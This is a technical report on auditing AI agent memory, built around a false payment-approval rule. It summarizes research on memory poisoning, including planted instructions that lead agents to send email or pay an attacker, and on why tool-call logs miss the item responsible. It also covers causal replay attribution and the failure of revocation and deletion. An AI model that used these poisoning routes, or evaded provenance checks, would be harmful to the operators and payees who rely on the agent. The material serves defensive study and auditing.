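A language model judge compared each delivered item with everything else the agent could see at that point, then read the rest of the run. It counted an item as acted on only if the record linked the item to a particular action. For example, the agent could have used a specific detail that no earlier source supplied for the same purpose, credited the item explicitly, or switched to the course it recommended straight after receiving it. General advice such as "run the tests" did not count without further evidence, since agents do that anyway. A program rejected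 any judgement if the judge had not read all the required steps in full.

On average, 71.5% to 98.6% of the items in a delivery were irrelevant to the task, depending on the configuration, and agents acted on only 0.40% to 4.08%. They left 51.3% to 79.7% of the relevant items unused. Of the 714 items that agents acted on in total, 421 helped (59%), 16 did harm (2%), 64 made no difference (9%), and the judge could not determine the effect of the other 213 (30%).

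These rates should not be applied to S1, because the coding agents received a lot of loosely related text, whereas S1 contains the exact rule that the payments followed. The method of looking for effects does still apply. About half of the items acted on were first acted on later than the step at which the agent first received the text, so checking only the next step would have missed them. Task success was also a poor guide to whether harmful use had occurred, since 5 of the 16 runs with harmful use still succeeded. Similarly, a payment that reached the right supplier on time may have been made under the false rule.

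Searching for false statements is also not enough to identify the harmful items. The evidence contradicted only 3 of the 16, and another 5 were irrelevant advice that the agent followed anyway. Ten other items helped the agent even though the evidence contradicted them, for instance because testing a wrong suggestion led it to the real fault.

MemUse describes what happened in a run, but it does not establish what would have happened without the item. That requires a causal test by replay. It would also be hard to tell with MemUse which item was used if N1, S1 and K1 were all in the context of one payment. They carry the same rule, so the payment would contain no detail that could have come from only one of them.

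### Two sessions with the same log

Many companies record much less than MemUse does, often just the names and times of the agent's tool calls. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) works out what such a log can and cannot show.

Leong represents a session as a retrieval-to-action provenance graph, G = (V, E). The nodes V are operations: writing to storage, retrieving from it, processing and acting. Each edge in E runs from one operation to a later one that used its output. Each node is labeled 1 if it leaves a logged tool call and 0 if not. The log therefore contains some of the nodes, with their times, and none of the edges.

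A deployment has coverage for an item if every path from that item to the action passes through a logged retrieval. Any action that depends on a covered item therefore has an earlier retrieval in the log. Leong found no exception in 289 successful attacks in which a planted instruction could reach the agent only through a logged memory tool, but none of the planned experiments alone was large enough to rule out an exception rate of 10%. The guarantee fails when the harness itself searches the memory and inserts the result, because the agent then makes no tool call.

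Even full coverage does not identify the item responsible. Write L(G) for the log that a session leaves. Two sessions can have L(G₁) = L(G₂) although different items drove the action. The payment agent could easily produce such a pair. Both sessions leave this log:

read invoice → search memory → issue payment

On Monday the search returns N1, and the agent pays after one approval because of it:

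N1 → search memory → issue payment

On Tuesday the harness places S1 in the context at the start of the session, with no tool call. The agent's search returns N2, which is accurate and has nothing to do with approvals. The agent pays after one approval because of S1:

S1 → insertion by the harness (not logged) → issue payment

N2 → search memory (no effect on the number of approvals)

An investigator with only the tool log would probably blame the search result both times. If the company deleted N1 on that basis, the error could no longer arise as it did on Monday, but it could still arise as it did on Tuesday, because S1 would still be in the store and the harness would still insert it. The company might also delete N2 by the same reasoning, even though N2 did not cause the error.

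Leong's experiments show the same pattern. In one set of 40 successful attacks, the agent looked up harmless decoy facts before sending the email 12 times, but the instruction that led to the email had reached the agent by another path.

The log is also a poor way to tell attacks from ordinary work. An agent that looks up a fact and then sends an email is usually doing its job. Across thirteen models, 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions showed the suspicious sequence. If one session in a hundred were an attack, at most 3.85% of the alarms would be real. An earlier version of the paper recommended using the sequence as a first filter for attacks, but Leong has withdrawn that advice.

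The company could tell Monday from Tuesday by logging the identifiers of the items each search returned, along with everything the harness inserted by itself. OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does, already defines entries for retrieval and memory operations that are separate from tool calls. With these, Monday's log would list N1, and Tuesday's would list S1 and N2. The logs would still show only which items were present, so if N1 and S1 were both in the context, the company would again need a replay to determine which one affected the decision.

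### Checking ancestry when the agent proposes an action

The harness can also use the links between items before a payment goes out. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared memory for groups of agents that does this. It stores agents, sources, memories, claims and actions in a graph, and each memory lists the items it came from. A summary can hide the fact that one of its sources was untrustworthy, but the list still leads back to that source.

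When an agent searches the memory, MAP-Graph first removes every record that the agent may not read. A summary is normally open only to agents that had access to all its restricted sources. The program then ranks the remaining records by multiplying two numbers:

score = similarity to the query × path trust

Path trust runs from 0 to 1 and is itself a product of factors for the trust placed in the sources, problems in the ancestry, losses through rewriting, permission, verification and the reliability of the writer. Suppose the company gives the supplier's email a source trust of 0.5 and marks it as untrusted. An untrusted ancestor multiplies the result by 0.25, one round of summarising by about 0.87, and the default for the writer by 0.95. If the factors for permission and verification are both 1, the path trust of S1 is

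0.5 × 0.25 × 0.87 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

A low score moves S1 down the list but doesn't remove it, so MAP-Graph checks again when the agent proposes an action. The required trust score rises with the risk, from 0.30 for an answer to 0.60 for an ordinary action and 0.85 for a high-risk one. If the score is below the threshold, MAP-Graph withholds content, asks for verification or refers the decision to a person. If any memory behind a high-risk action has an untrusted, private or revoked ancestor, MAP-Graph blocks the action. This check would stop a payment based on S1 if the company had classed payments as high-risk.

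Wang and colleagues tested MAP-Graph on 2,700 synthetic tasks in which four agents worked in turn and no action had real effects. It let through an impermissible action in 1.5% of tasks, compared with 20.8% for a version that kept similar labels on each record but traced ancestry only to the record's direct inputs. On the 450 tasks with a poisoned source, the rates were zero for MAP-Graph and 36.4% for the other version. MAP-Graph also allowed 90.2% of the tasks with nothing wrong in them, so its low error rate did not come from refusing everything. It chose exactly the right response in 72.7% of all tasks, and most of its errors were safe responses of the wrong kind, such as withholding content when it should have blocked the action.

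The parts of the system prevent different failures. Without the check at the time of action, impermissible actions rose to 27.0%. Without the permission filter, task success rose from 95.0% to 96.0%, but every observed attempt at an unauthorised read succeeded. An operator who tracked only task success would have mistaken the filter's removal for an improvement.

MAP-Graph's measured overhead is modest. It used about 4,815 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task, compared with 5,008 for an ordinary shared memory and 3,397 for no memory. Its graph averaged 40 nodes and 247 edges per task, and a reduced version with 25 nodes and 71 edges performed almost as well. The token counts exclude the work of building the graph, and Wang and colleagues did not report delays because they ran the models on shared remote servers.

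It is less clear how well MAP-Graph would work for the accounts-payable agent. MAP-Graph does not infer from the text whether a source is poisoned or private, and the benchmark supplied those labels. The company did not know that N1 was false when it arrived, though it could have marked all supplier emails as untrusted on questions of policy. MAP-Graph also cleared its memory between tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about a rule that spreads over weeks. Its permissions cover who may read a record, not which invoices a rule applies to, so they would not have caught the rule's extension from one supplier to all suppliers. It also checks only the records that an agent retrieves, so it would not check A1.

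Blocking a mixed summary from high-risk actions also blocks the accurate information in it. S1 combines the false note with two accurate ones, so the agent could not use it for a payment even if it needed only the part that came from N2. Zhan and colleagues found an extreme form of this problem when they gave each memory the strictest label of any of its sources, and agents completed only 5.1% of authorised tasks. The test of MAP-Graph barely covers it, because 900 of the 960 tasks in which the right answer was to allow the action had clean memories. Until someone rebuilds S1 from N2 and N3 alone, the company would have to either stop payments that rely on S1 or refer them to a person.

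## Measuring whether a retained change altered behaviour

Suppose the log shows that N1 was in the context when the agent paid the seventh invoice after one approval. The agent might have done the same without N1, for example because the invoice form had room for only one approver's name. A retained change's influence is the difference between what the agent did and what it would have done without that change. An investigator can estimate this by counterfactual replay, rerunning a recorded episode with one thing changed to see whether the outcome changes.

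A survey, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), writes the comparison as

ΔU(e_i) = U(τ) − U(τ[e_i → ∅])

Here τ is the recorded run, e_i is one event in it, and U is a score for the outcome. The investigator deletes, replaces or neutralises the event, reruns the agent from that point, and subtracts the new score from the old one to get ΔU. For a payment, U could be 1 if the agent followed company policy and 0 if it did not. If the real run scored 0 and the rerun without N1 scores 1, then ΔU is −1 and N1 appears to have caused the agent to break policy.

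Deleting S1 would also remove its two accurate notes, so a different result might come from losing those. Replacing only S1's sentence about approvals would test the effect of the false rule alone.

### Erasing a technique from an agent's notes

Cloos and colleagues made this kind of comparison with three of the agents that had spent thirty hours on their simulated island. For each agent, they erased every mention of one piece of knowledge from its two memory files. They then gave the edited agent and an intact copy four goals, with five one-hour runs per goal.

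Agent 2's notes recorded that throwing a rock hard enough produces extra blocks. The island starts with twelve blocks, enough for two towers of five. The intact agent built six such towers on average and the edited one built two. Scores on the other three goals did not change, so the editing is unlikely to have simply damaged the memory as a whole.

An item can also help with one task and hinder another. Agent 1 had learned to throw a block in mid-jump. Without that technique, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the island's highest point, but it did better when the goal was to get as many objects up there as possible. Cloos and colleagues suggest that it fell back on placing objects by hand, which is slower but more reliable. Similarly, erasing N1 might make payments compliant with policy but slower, so the company should decide which outcomes to measure before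 it starts.

The five runs retest the same memory files, so the experiment covers three histories and cannot show how often such effects occur. Agents can also relearn what someone has erased. Two of the thirteen agents that started with blank memories built more than two towers within their hour, so they must have learned how to make blocks. In a rerun of a payment, the agent could open the supplier's old email and write N1 again, unless the investigator removes the email too.

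### Varying one sentence about the user

Hagar's audit of election questions is better designed to measure small effects. It ran each combination of six models, five questions and ten memory conditions ten times, for a total of 3,000 trials. It paired every trial that included a memory with one that didn't but used the same model, question and order of search results.

One memory was a placebo, containing only the fact that the user kept a houseplant on their desk. It had no detectable effect on the sources cited, so the mere presence of a memory did not explain the other results. To test each difference, Hagar randomly swapped the "memory" and "no memory" labels within pairs 100,000 times and compared the real difference with the shuffled ones.

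Models cited an article containing misinformation 6.3 percentage points more often, on average, when they had a memory that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 cited such articles in 54% of answers with the memory and 24% without it, while the three OpenAI models never cited them. A company that measures the influence of a memory and then changes its model would therefore have to measure it again.

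The choice of outcome measure also affects the result. The Claude models cited about seven of the ten available sources, so a memory of a preferred publisher mostly moved that publisher higher in the list. The GPT models cited about three, so the same memory often determined whether the publisher appeared at all. Counting cited publishers alone would have missed much of the effect on the Claude models.

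### Replaying a decision from a saved state

To explain a past payment, an investigator needs to restart the agent just before it decided to pay. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, did this for agents with poisoned memories. At each point where an agent was about to act, they restored the saved state and let the agent continue with its four retrieved memories. They then reran it once for each memory, with that memory neutralised. All the runs used the same model settings, tool state, copy of the environment and random seed.

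To neutralise a memory, a language model rewrites it without the suspected harmful instruction and keeps the harmless facts. Pan and colleagues discarded a pair of runs if the rewriting had failed to remove the harmful part or had damaged the rest. They then asked four yes-or-no questions about each remaining pair:

- Did the agent's next action change?
- Did an attack that had succeeded now fail?
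- Did a policy violation disappear?
- Did the agent complete a legitimate task that it had failed before?

They repeated each pair three times and took the majority answer to each question. Nobody was attacking the agent in the payment case, but the third question would still apply.

Harmful memories were rare. Across three benchmarks and three agents, about 3% to 11% of the candidate memories changed any of the four answers to yes. Pan and colleagues use the example of an agent that books flights to illustrate why reading the memories is not enough. A strange-looking memory is harmless, while a routine-looking one causes the agent to send the payment to an attacker.

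Replaying every decision would be too slow for a live service, so Pan and colleagues used the replay results to train a smaller model that predicts the four answers before the agent acts. A second model then rewrites any memory with a high predicted risk. In one test with dormant malicious memories, this reduced successful attacks from 77.4% to 3.3% and raised completed tasks from 11.5% to 56.1%. The method added about 1.5 seconds to each task, and direct replay was roughly twenty times slower.

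The predictions are still far from exact. On the hardest benchmark, their average precision was at most 0.24. Random ranking would score about 0.04, and ranking every harmful memory above every harmless one would score 1. A prediction may be good enough to hold a payment for review, but with only fourteen past payments to check, the company can run the replays instead.

It would also have to specify what the rewriting model should remove, because N1 reads like an ordinary business rule. Pan and colleagues neutralise only one memory at a time, so their method can miss effects that depend on several memories.

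### Changing one part of a stored record

Comparing an agent with and without its memory may not show which feature of the memory the agent relies on. Xu, Yang and colleagues (*REPLAYLENS*, 2026) study agents that read a list of past actions and the score each received. They change one relationship in the list at a time, for example by swapping the scores of two actions, moving an action and its score together to another position, or renaming the actions throughout.

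Xu, Yang and colleagues tested five pairs of small trained memory systems. Both members of each pair made the same choices with the original records and with no records. When the researchers moved intact records to new positions, one member of each pair never changed its decisions, while the other changed between 54% and 80% of them. A test that only switched the memory on and off would have found no difference.

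GPT-6 Astra behaved more sensibly on these tests. Swapping scores changed 81% of its choices, after a correction for random variation, but moving intact records changed none. Wrong scores could also keep affecting the agent after it gathered new evidence. In one experiment, it read the altered scores and then ran three fresh trials of its own, but its final result averaged 0.359 instead of 0.618. In 24 debugging tasks, it chose a different first fix in 60% of runs but submitted a different final fix in only 17%, so it recovered from many bad starts.

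These tests need structured records and a fixed set of choices, but the same approach works on S1. The investigator could change "$5,000" to "$2,000" in S1 and rerun the invoice for $3,200. If the agent now asks for a second approval, it was following the threshold in S1.

### Three ways to measure the effect of a step

Each rerun requires a choice about how to handle the decisions the agent makes after the change. A language model's output is partly random, so those decisions may differ for reasons unrelated to N1. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) defines three effects that differ in how these later decisions are handled.

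In Mahale's notation, the agent takes action a_k at step k using random noise u_k, and the outcome Y has the value y_fact in the recorded run. The investigator draws many new actions a′_k for step k from the same agent, averages the resulting outcomes, and subtracts y_fact. Mahale avoids removing a step because that would put the agent in a situation it never normally meets.

The marginal total effect lets every later step decide again with fresh noise:

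TE_marg(k) = E[Y | do(a_k := a′_k), fresh u_j for every j > k] − y_fact

The common-random-numbers total effect lets the later steps decide again but gives them the same noise as in the recorded run:

TE_crn(k) = E[Y | do(a_k := a′_k), u_j = u_j^fact for every j > k] − y_fact

The direct effect forces every later step to repeat its recorded action:

DE(k) = E[Y | do(a_k := a′_k), a_j = a_j^fact for every j > k] − y_fact

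E stands for an average, and "do" means the investigator sets the action instead of waiting for it to occur. Subtracting the direct effect from the common-random-numbers effect leaves the mediated effect, the part that passes through later decisions.

### A worked chain of four steps

Mahale compares the measures on a small artificial chain in which the true causes are known. Each step produces 0 or 1. Steps 0 and 2 are coin flips that have no connection to the outcome. Step 1, a retrieval, is also a coin flip. Step 3 is a tool call that copies the result of step 1 with probability q = 0.9 and does the opposite otherwise. It draws u₃ between 0 and 1 and copies if u₃ is below 0.9. The outcome is

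y = w·a₁ + (1 − w)·a₃, with w = 0.5

so the retrieval affects the outcome both directly and through the tool call. In the recorded run the four actions were 0, 1, 1 and 1, u₃ was 0.770, and y was 1.

| Measure | Step 0 (inert) | Step 1 (decisive retrieval) | Step 2 (inert) | Step 3 (tool call) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal total effect | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Common-random-numbers total effect | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.05 |
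| Direct effect | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Mediated effect | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The marginal measure gives the inert first step the same score as the decisive retrieval. When the investigator redraws step 0, the retrieval also gets fresh noise and becomes a coin flip again, so the average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5, a score of −0.50. Redrawing the retrieval itself gives the same score. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every run of this chain, so extra reruns cannot separate them. An investigator using this measure could therefore attribute a payment to an irrelevant step, such as formatting the invoice date.

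With common random numbers, redrawing step 0 leaves the retrieval at 1 and the tool call at 1, so the effect is 0. Redrawing the retrieval gives 1 half the time and 0 the other half. Because u₃ is still 0.770, the tool call copies the retrieval's value each time, so the outcome averages 0.5 and the effect is −0.50.

For the direct effect, the tool call is held at 1 whatever the retrieval returns. The outcome is 1 when the retrieval returns 1 and 0.5 when it returns 0. The average is 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. This estimate depends on an unusual combination, because the tool call would produce 1 only one time in ten after a retrieval of 0. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how plausible the forced actions are.

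### When the decisive step scores zero

Common random numbers can fail too. On about one run in ten, u₃ is 0.9 or higher and the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval. Suppose the retrieval gave 1. The tool call then gives 0, and y = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If the investigator changes the retrieval to 0 and keeps the noise, the tool call gives 1 and y = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 again, so the decisive retrieval scores zero. The marginal effect is also zero on these runs.

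The retrieval still affects the outcome on such a run. If the tool call stays at its recorded 0, the average outcome falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the direct effect is −0.25, and the mediated effect cancels it. The condition that produces this zero total effect arose in 9.74% of 20,000 simulated runs. A zero total effect on one recorded payment therefore doesn't show that the note behind it had no influence.

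The cancellation is exact only when w is 0.5. In the same kind of run with w = 0.4, the retrieval has an effect of 0.10 instead of 0, still much smaller than usual. Mahale does not know how often real agents produce such cancellations. One could easily arise if S1 made the agent plan for a single approval but also prompted it to look up the company's policy, which requires two.

A step also scores zero if redrawing it always gives the same action. Mahale treats this zero as a missing measurement and suggests reporting how often the redrawn action differed. Many memory searches return the same items whenever the query and the store are the same, so to test N1, the investigator would have to change the store or the text the search returned.

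Methods also differ on which step to name as the cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the marginal measure and handles its confusion by picking the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero. This is the last point at which a different decision could have changed the outcome. On 60 recorded runs of the chain, Shah's rule picked the tool call every time, while the common-random-numbers effect was largest at the retrieval in 52 runs. Mahale considers both answers defensible. In the company's case, Shah's rule would identify the payment request, where the company could add a check, and the common-random-numbers measure would identify the retrieval of the item the company needs to withdraw.

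### Two memories with the same content

Testing one item at a time can miss every item that caused the behaviour. If S1 and K1 are both in the context and each states the whole false rule, deleting either one changes nothing because the other remains. The opposite problem arises if S1 contains only the $5,000 threshold and K1 contains only the instruction to collect one approval below it, because neither has any effect without the other.

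| Items in the context | Approvals collected if each states the whole rule | Approvals collected if each states half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 2 |
| S1 only | 1 | 2 |
| K1 only | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Deleting one item from the full set reveals the problem in the right-hand column but not the one in the middle column. Adding one item to an empty set does the reverse, so an investigator needs to try both.

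Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemCredit*, build this variation into their measure. The credit of a memory m_i depends on the set S of other memories present:

Δ_i(S) = V(S ∪ {m_i}) − V(S)

where V is the expected result from a given starting state. They measure it with S empty, partly full and close to the limit on length. In the middle column of the table, S1 would get credit for changing the decision when K1 is absent and zero credit when K1 is present. The second result then shows that S1 is redundant in that context, and not that it is harmless.

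Guo and colleagues ran 1,041 such comparisons on 45 tasks in a text-based simulation of household chores. In 86.9% of them, adding the memory made no measurable difference. Credit averaged 0.176 just after the agent had failed at something and 0.029 otherwise. Credit had almost no correlation with how relevant the memory looked (−0.011), so the company should not assume that the top search result caused a payment.

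Guo and colleagues also trained a small model to predict credit. Its predictions correlated only modestly with the measured values (0.22), but agents that used them to choose memories completed 86.6% of 134 new tasks, compared with 65.7% for agents that chose memories by keyword search under the same length limit. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the selection method may miss memories that are useful only together.

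The Shapley value, which Shah applies to an agent's steps, is another way to handle combinations. It averages the effect of adding an item over every order in which the items could be added. S1 and K1 would each get half the credit in both columns of the table. That division is fair, but the company could not use it to decide what to delete. If each item states the whole rule, the company has to delete both to stop the single approval in that context, but if each states half, deleting either one is enough.

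With only N1, S1 and K1, the company could test all eight combinations. Running each combination three times for each of the fourteen payments would take 336 reruns. Payments made after A1 went into service would also need reruns with the adapter unloaded, since A1 may have learned the same rule, and this doubles the number of combinations for those payments. With twenty items there would be more than a million combinations per payment, so an investigator would have to test a sample. Finding out which training transcripts taught A1 the rule is a different problem, which belongs with the methods for changing model weights.

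### Reruns that differ when nothing has changed

All these comparisons assume that an unchanged rerun would repeat the original, but reruns on hosted models often differ. Outputs can vary even with the temperature set to zero, a common precaution that makes the model choose its most probable next token every time. Mahale cites a test by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 answers to one prompt at this setting included 80 different versions. The first difference appeared at the 103rd token.

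The cause was the way servers batch requests from different users. The calculation for one request can vary slightly with server load, and a tiny difference can change a token. With software that removed this dependence, all 1,000 answers were the same. Even then, a different graphics processor or software version can alter the output. If the provider has retired the model that made the fourteen payments, a rerun on its successor tests a different agent.

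An investigator should therefore begin with a null replay, which reruns the episode with nothing changed. Suppose a payment leads to a single approval in nine of ten null replays and in eight of ten reruns without N1. That difference is too small to count as evidence. Mahale's rule is to report no effect smaller than the variation in the null replay.

Xu, Yang and colleagues apply a similar correction directly. They run each condition twice and calculate

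T = average disagreement between the two conditions − average disagreement between repeats of the same condition

If the change had no effect, T should average zero however variable the model is.

Random variation also makes common random numbers difficult to use with language models. A model typically chooses a token by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and finding where it falls in a list of probabilities. Removing N1 shifts those probabilities, so the same draw may now select another token. Mahale shows that the best possible matching of two distributions p and q makes them agree with probability

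1 − TV(p, q)

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. At a distance of 0.18, that method agrees 82% of the time. Simply reusing the draw agreed between 63% and 0.4% of the time, depending on the size of the vocabulary and the shape of the distribution. These figures come from artificial distributions, not from a language model. The better method also needs the probabilities from the original run, and few operators are likely to have kept them.

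### What an operator has to record

Mahale turns these conditions into a specification with four cumulative levels. L0 is what European law would require a provider to file: a general description of the system, plus logs as detailed as the provider chooses. This is enough to monitor the system as a whole. At L1, an investigator can put the steps behind one decision in order. At L2, the investigator can rerun a chosen step while keeping the rest of the run's randomness fixed, and so measure the common-random-numbers and direct effects. L3 is for findings that must hold up when someone disputes them.

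| Level | Requirement | What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | R1 | An identifier for the run, the order of its steps, and which earlier output each step used | Holding earlier steps fixed, which all three effects require |
| L1 | R2 | The type of each step, such as a model call, memory read or tool call | Choosing a change that is valid for that step |
| L1 | R3 | The inputs and outputs of each step, or hashes with the contents kept elsewhere | Replacing a real output with an altered one |
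| L1 | R4 | A fixed rule for scoring the outcome, with no model call in it | Measuring an effect without adding noise from the scoring |
| L2 | R5 | A key for each random draw that depends only on the run, step and repetition | The common-random-numbers effect; without the key, the result becomes the marginal effect |
| L2 | R6 | The model's probabilities at each draw | Closer matching of the two runs, and so a more precise mediated effect |
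| L2 | R7 | The exact model, software and hardware versions | Separating a change in the agent from a change in the server |
| L2 | R8 | Whether each tool has side effects, and whether they are reversible | Rerunning a step without repeating a harmful action |
| L2 | R9 | The outside information each tool read, and when | Comparing two runs in the same circumstances |
| L3 | R10 | The run's records, kept for as long as the system's documentation | Measuring an effect when a dispute arises years later |
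| L3 | R11 | One party responsible for the whole run, or a shared identifier across parties | Reassembling a run that several companies handled |
| L3 | R12 | Effects with their plus or minus signs, and how often a derived ratio was undefined | Detecting direct and mediated effects that oppose each other |

R8 matters most for the accounts-payable agent's safety. A rerun must not send the supplier another $3,200, so the harness has to block calls to the real payment tool and log each blocked call. The investigator could substitute a simulated tool that returns the same confirmation.

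R12 covers a less obvious error, which is dividing the mediated effect by the total effect and reporting the result as a share. In one of Mahale's examples, the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is +0.40, so the total is +0.30 and the mediated share would be four-thirds. Reporting only this ratio would hide that the retrieval pushed the outcome in two directions, as the signs of the two effects show.

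The requirements differ in the resources they need. R5 needs none if the operator includes it in the original design, but nobody can add it to a completed run. R6 needs the most, and estimates are still possible without it, though less precise. Several other requirements mainly change the format of the log.

The specification covers one run at a time. It would help the company find out whether S1 changed the seventh payment, but the company would still need its inventory to learn that, weeks earlier, the agent had written S1 from N1.

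Nobody has tried the specification on a deployed system, and Mahale estimated its costs by reasoning rather than measurement. Mahale also designed an experiment to test whether operators' existing logs identify the steps that actually caused a decision. No working agent in a regulated business was available for the experiment, so Mahale published the plan without results.

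## Why deleting an item often leaves its influence in place

Suppose the reruns show that the false rule caused the single approvals. Deleting N1 would still leave the rule in S1 and K1, and A1 may have learned it. Memory products also offer several operations for retiring an item, including deletion, and these have different effects even on N1 itself.

### Five ways to take an item out of use

| Operation | Storage | Retrieval | Use in decisions | Effect on N1 |
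|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Erases the item; a soft delete only hides it | Searches no longer find it | Ends for this item, but copies still work | The supplier's claim disappears from memory |
| Expiry | Keeps the item until a set date or event, and sometimes afterwards | Stops at that date if the harness checks it | Continues as normal until then | N1 stays in force for 90 days, long enough for many payments |
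| Correction | Adds a new version; the old one may stay in the history | Should return only the new version | Follows the new text | N1 now calls for two approvals |
| Revocation | Keeps the item and marks it invalid | Stops only if the search checks the mark | Should end | N1 remains as evidence of what went wrong |
| Quarantine | Keeps the item, hidden or set apart | Stops until someone reviews it | Pauses | N1 has no effect while the accountant checks the policy |

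None of these operations changes S1, K1 or A1 unless the system also follows the links between them.

Quarantine is suitable when the accountant first has doubts, because the company can reverse it. Once the accountant has confirmed the policy, revocation keeps the evidence needed to explain the fourteen payments. Full deletion may still be necessary if someone has a legal right to have personal data in an item erased. A correction leaves the right answer in the store, so the agent has less reason to go back to the supplier's email.

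Expiry does not always remove an item from memory. Munirathinam's memory format lets an operator choose whether old items are forgotten, archived or only demoted. A demoted note ranks lower in searches, but it could still come up in a search about approvals if few other notes mention them.

The operator also has to check that the deletion worked. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory and their repair, compares the store before and after, rather than treating a delete command or the agent's own report as proof. The harmful content must be gone, and the harmless memories must still exist in substance. This comparison covers only what the memory system exposes, so a hidden cache could still hold the item.

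### Revoked records that still reach the agent

Many memory systems mark an outdated fact as invalid but keep it so that auditors can see what the agent believed at an earlier date. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether five such systems keep invalid facts from reaching the agent. They loaded each system with a revoked policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and gave the returned text to a model that had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. They ran ten trials for each combination of nine scenarios and nine models. In one scenario, which is close to the payment case, the revoked policy lets a single reviewer approve a software release.

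The revocation took two forms. One was explicit and used the system's own fields, such as an expiry date. The other was plain text stating that a new policy replaced the old one, which left the system to update its own records.

| System | After an explicit revocation | After plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned the revoked policy every time | Recorded the revocation in 4 of 9 scenarios |
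| Zep | Not possible through its interface | Recorded it in 6 of 9, but did not show the mark to applications |
| mem0 | Withheld the policy by default; returned it every time with the filter off | Recorded it in none |
| langmem | Kept no revoked record | Recorded it in none |
| cognee | Kept no revoked record | Recorded it in none |

The standard filter in mem0 worked for explicit revocations, so the paper's summary is too strong when it states that no system enforces revocation by default. The statement fairly describes the plain-text results, which are closer to how an accountant might correct an agent in conversation.

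When Graphiti, or mem0 with its filter off, returned the revoked policy, that policy ranked above its replacement in every scenario. Shen and colleagues suggest that old policies tended to use more absolute wording, which similarity searches rank higher. Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%), and in 77.8% of trials in the software-release scenario. The rate varied from 15.0% to 60.0% between models and was unrelated to their capability tier. The models received the text of both policies without the revocation mark, so even a very capable model could not reliably tell which was current.

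A filter that removed marked records before the agent read them reduced unsafe actions to zero. Telling the agent to ignore outdated facts reduced unsafe actions only to 37.2%. Checking the chosen action afterwards reduced them only to 18.1%, even though the checker had received the revoked texts, which a deployed checker would probably not have.

The filter relies on a mark, so for systems without one, Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks for two facts about the same subject with incompatible values and withholds the older one. It eliminated unsafe actions on mem0 after plain-text updates, but on Zep it reduced them only from 364 to 315 of 810 trials. An early version used search ranking to infer which fact was older. On a store without dates, it withheld the current policy and raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%. The guard now keeps both facts and reports a conflict when it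 can't determine which is older.

### When the agent writes the rule down again

Filtering out a revoked record does not remove conclusions that the agent has already drawn from it. The accounts-payable agent might save an entry such as "Paid after one approval, in line with policy" for each of the fourteen payments. Nobody has revoked those entries, and a later run could treat them as precedent.

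Shen and colleagues tested this on Graphiti by storing the decisions of agents that had followed a revoked policy, then giving new agents three related tasks in sequence with the filter on. When they stored each decision as an explicit record, the new agents acted unsafely in 71.6% of runs on the first task and 83.1% on the third. When they passed the decisions through Graphiti's normal fact extraction, only 22 of 358 remained as active records, and the unsafe rate was 7.5% to 12.8%. An application that explicitly logs its agent's decisions in memory is therefore at much greater risk than one that relies on the memory system's normal extraction.

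A second agent provides little protection if it reads the same store. In another test, a reviewing agent received its own question and never saw the first agent's proposal. It chose the unsafe action in 96.3% of the runs where the first agent had done so. The rate was 81.7% without the first agent's saved decision, so most of the problem came from the revoked policy itself. Filtering every agent's reads brought the rate to zero. A second agent used as the company's second approver would need the same filter or, better, a separate source for the policy.

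### Recovering a secret after deletion

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) studied full deletion of a source record. They gave an agent an invented secret code, built a summary of its memory, and then deleted the original message. A matched agent went through the same steps but never received the code. If only the first agent can produce the code afterwards, its earlier exposure must be the reason.

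When asked one direct question, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct revealed the code in 68.0% of 200 cases, while the matched agent never did. The summary was made by joining the stored messages together, so it was certain to contain a copy of the code. The result shows how easily an agent reveals what a summary retains, but not how often summaries in real products retain deleted items.

Saleh and colleagues measure three outcomes separately. Reconstruction means that the agent gives the exact code after the deletion. Commitment means that the recovered code goes back into persistent memory. The last outcome, which they call activation, is narrower than activation as defined earlier: the agent gives the code again in a new session that has no transcript of the first. None of them involves an outside action such as a payment. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*,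 a review of work up to November 2026, cite these results:

| What the operator does | Reconstruction | Commitment | Recall in a new session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the source only | 73.5% | 73.5% | 51.0% |
| Also blocks any new write of the exact code | 73.5% | 0% | 68.0% |
| Deletes the source and removes or rebuilds every summary made from it | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Blocking the write did not remove the copy already in the summary. The rise from 51.0% to 68.0% does not mean that blocking made recall easier, because Saleh and colleagues show that the required answer format can reverse such comparisons. When the format matched the scoring program, writing the code back increased Qwen's later recall from 64 of 76 cases to all 76, but it had no consistent effect on two other models.

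The secret can also survive without a complete copy. In another experiment, the memory held a code's three parts in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them. None of the 1,248 memory states contained the full code, but the three models rebuilt it in 61.5% to 99.0% of cases. When one part was missing, they never produced the whole code, but they usually revealed the other two parts. Similarly, if one note mentioned a $5,000 threshold and another said that small invoices need one approval, a search for N1's sentence would find neither note.

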